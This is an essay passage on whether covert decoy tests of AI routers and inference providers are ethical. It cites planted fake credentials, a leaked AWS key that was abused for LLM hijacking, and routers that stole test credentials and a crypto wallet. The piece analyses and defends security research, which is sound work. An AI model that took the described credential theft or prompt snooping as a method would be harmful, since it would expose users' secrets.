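The academic teams that extracted data from commercial models also tested before telling the vendors, but they could have asked first without ruining the experiment. Asking first would have ruined Moore's test, because a dishonest seller who knew about it would have left the decoys alone until it ended, and a careless provider might have tightened its procedures for a few weeks. Questioning the breached providers would not have helped either, because they would honestly have said that they knew of no breach. Moore also could not ask permission from the companies behind the systems he could not identify.

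Researchers in other fields use undercover tests for the same reason. In a hiring study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with white-sounding names received about 50% more calls than those with Black-sounding names. If the employers had known about the study, they could have treated the applications equally while it ran.

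American law sometimes protects testers who hide their purpose. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court let a Black woman sue over false claims that no flats were available, even though she was testing for discrimination and did not intend to rent one. The ruling concerned housing law, so it would not protect Moore.

One could object that planting a password, unlike anything in the résumé study, might tempt someone into a crime they would not otherwise commit. This objection would be stronger if passwords in prompts were unusual. But Panfilov and colleagues found real passwords and API keys in the records of AI agents, so anyone reading customers' prompts is likely to come across them anyway.

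### When an unannounced test is defensible

The test should not use any real person's data, and Moore avoided doing so by inventing every secret. Chaofan Shou, another researcher, studied about six terabytes of records from a Chinese AI router and reported finding working credentials for government bodies and companies including Xiaomi and Huawei. *Исследователь купил 6 ТБ данных Anthropic Claude с китайского LLM-маршрутизатора* (2026) says in its headline that he bought the records. The records showed what a router's logs can contain, but studying them exposed real customers' secrets to another stranger.

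The decoys also need to be harmless if stolen. In 2024 the security company Permiso deliberately published a key that gave access to AI models on an AWS account it had set up. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that attackers used the key to run more than 75,000 prompts in two days, mostly for sexual roleplay, with a small share involving child sexual abuse. Permiso learned how such attackers operate, but it also gave them a working service. Moore's keys led to empty accounts, so he could detect the theft without giving the thieves AI models to use.

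A smaller experiment can sometimes answer the question. Researchers from the University of California tested 428 AI routers with decoy credentials and a cryptocurrency wallet. Bitcoinist's *Crypto Security Faces New Test As Rogue AI Agents Emerge* reports that 17 routers accessed the researchers' AWS credentials and one emptied the wallet, taking less than $50. Receiving other people's traffic is much harder to justify than monitoring decoys, but Shou, who also worked on that study, wrote that the team had got routers to forward traffic to it and could take over about 400 machines within hours.

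Moore needed far more prompts because he wanted to compare many routes over several months. Two million prompts spread evenly over 2,000 routes come to about seven per route per day, though the actual distribution may have been less even. A tester should still limit the traffic to each provider, since a small host would notice a burst that a large one would not.

Once a decoy reveals a break-in, the tester should warn that provider immediately, even if this spoils the rest of the experiment. Otherwise real customers keep losing data while the researcher collects better evidence. Dragos warned the three breached providers before it published, and by leaving out their names it gave them a chance to explain themselves before customers judged them. However, customers may need a provider's name to know which passwords to replace. If a provider does not warn its customers within a short, fixed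 period, naming it becomes easier to justify.

A company also deserves a chance to answer before a researcher accuses it by name. The Reuters report that named MiniMax included the company's explanation, which was essential because a link can be opened for several reasons. Asking MiniMax about the Feishu chat and the attempted downloads in enough detail for it to check its records would have been better still.

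### Contract terms and objections

It is unclear whether Moore broke any service's terms. He used the services to process text, as intended, and did not try to bypass a model's safeguards or enter anyone else's account. A term that forbids security testing or false information could still cover his prompts. But he would normally have agreed only to the terms of the companies he dealt with directly, not those of the other providers his prompts passed through.

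In their reported replies, none of the companies objected to the test itself. MiniMax disputed what its link collection meant, and Atlas Cloud said MiniMax's explanation matched its own findings. AWS had been less welcoming in 2024, when it complained that Permiso's researchers had "deliberately disregarded security best practices".

OpenRouter worked with Moore's team and is adapting their method to test its providers continuously. Endpoints that lost zero-data-retention status must pass validation before they get it back. OpenRouter could also write surprise tests into its contracts, so that providers consent in advance without knowing which prompts contain decoys. An outside researcher would still need to test OpenRouter itself, because it can read the same prompts as the providers it checks.
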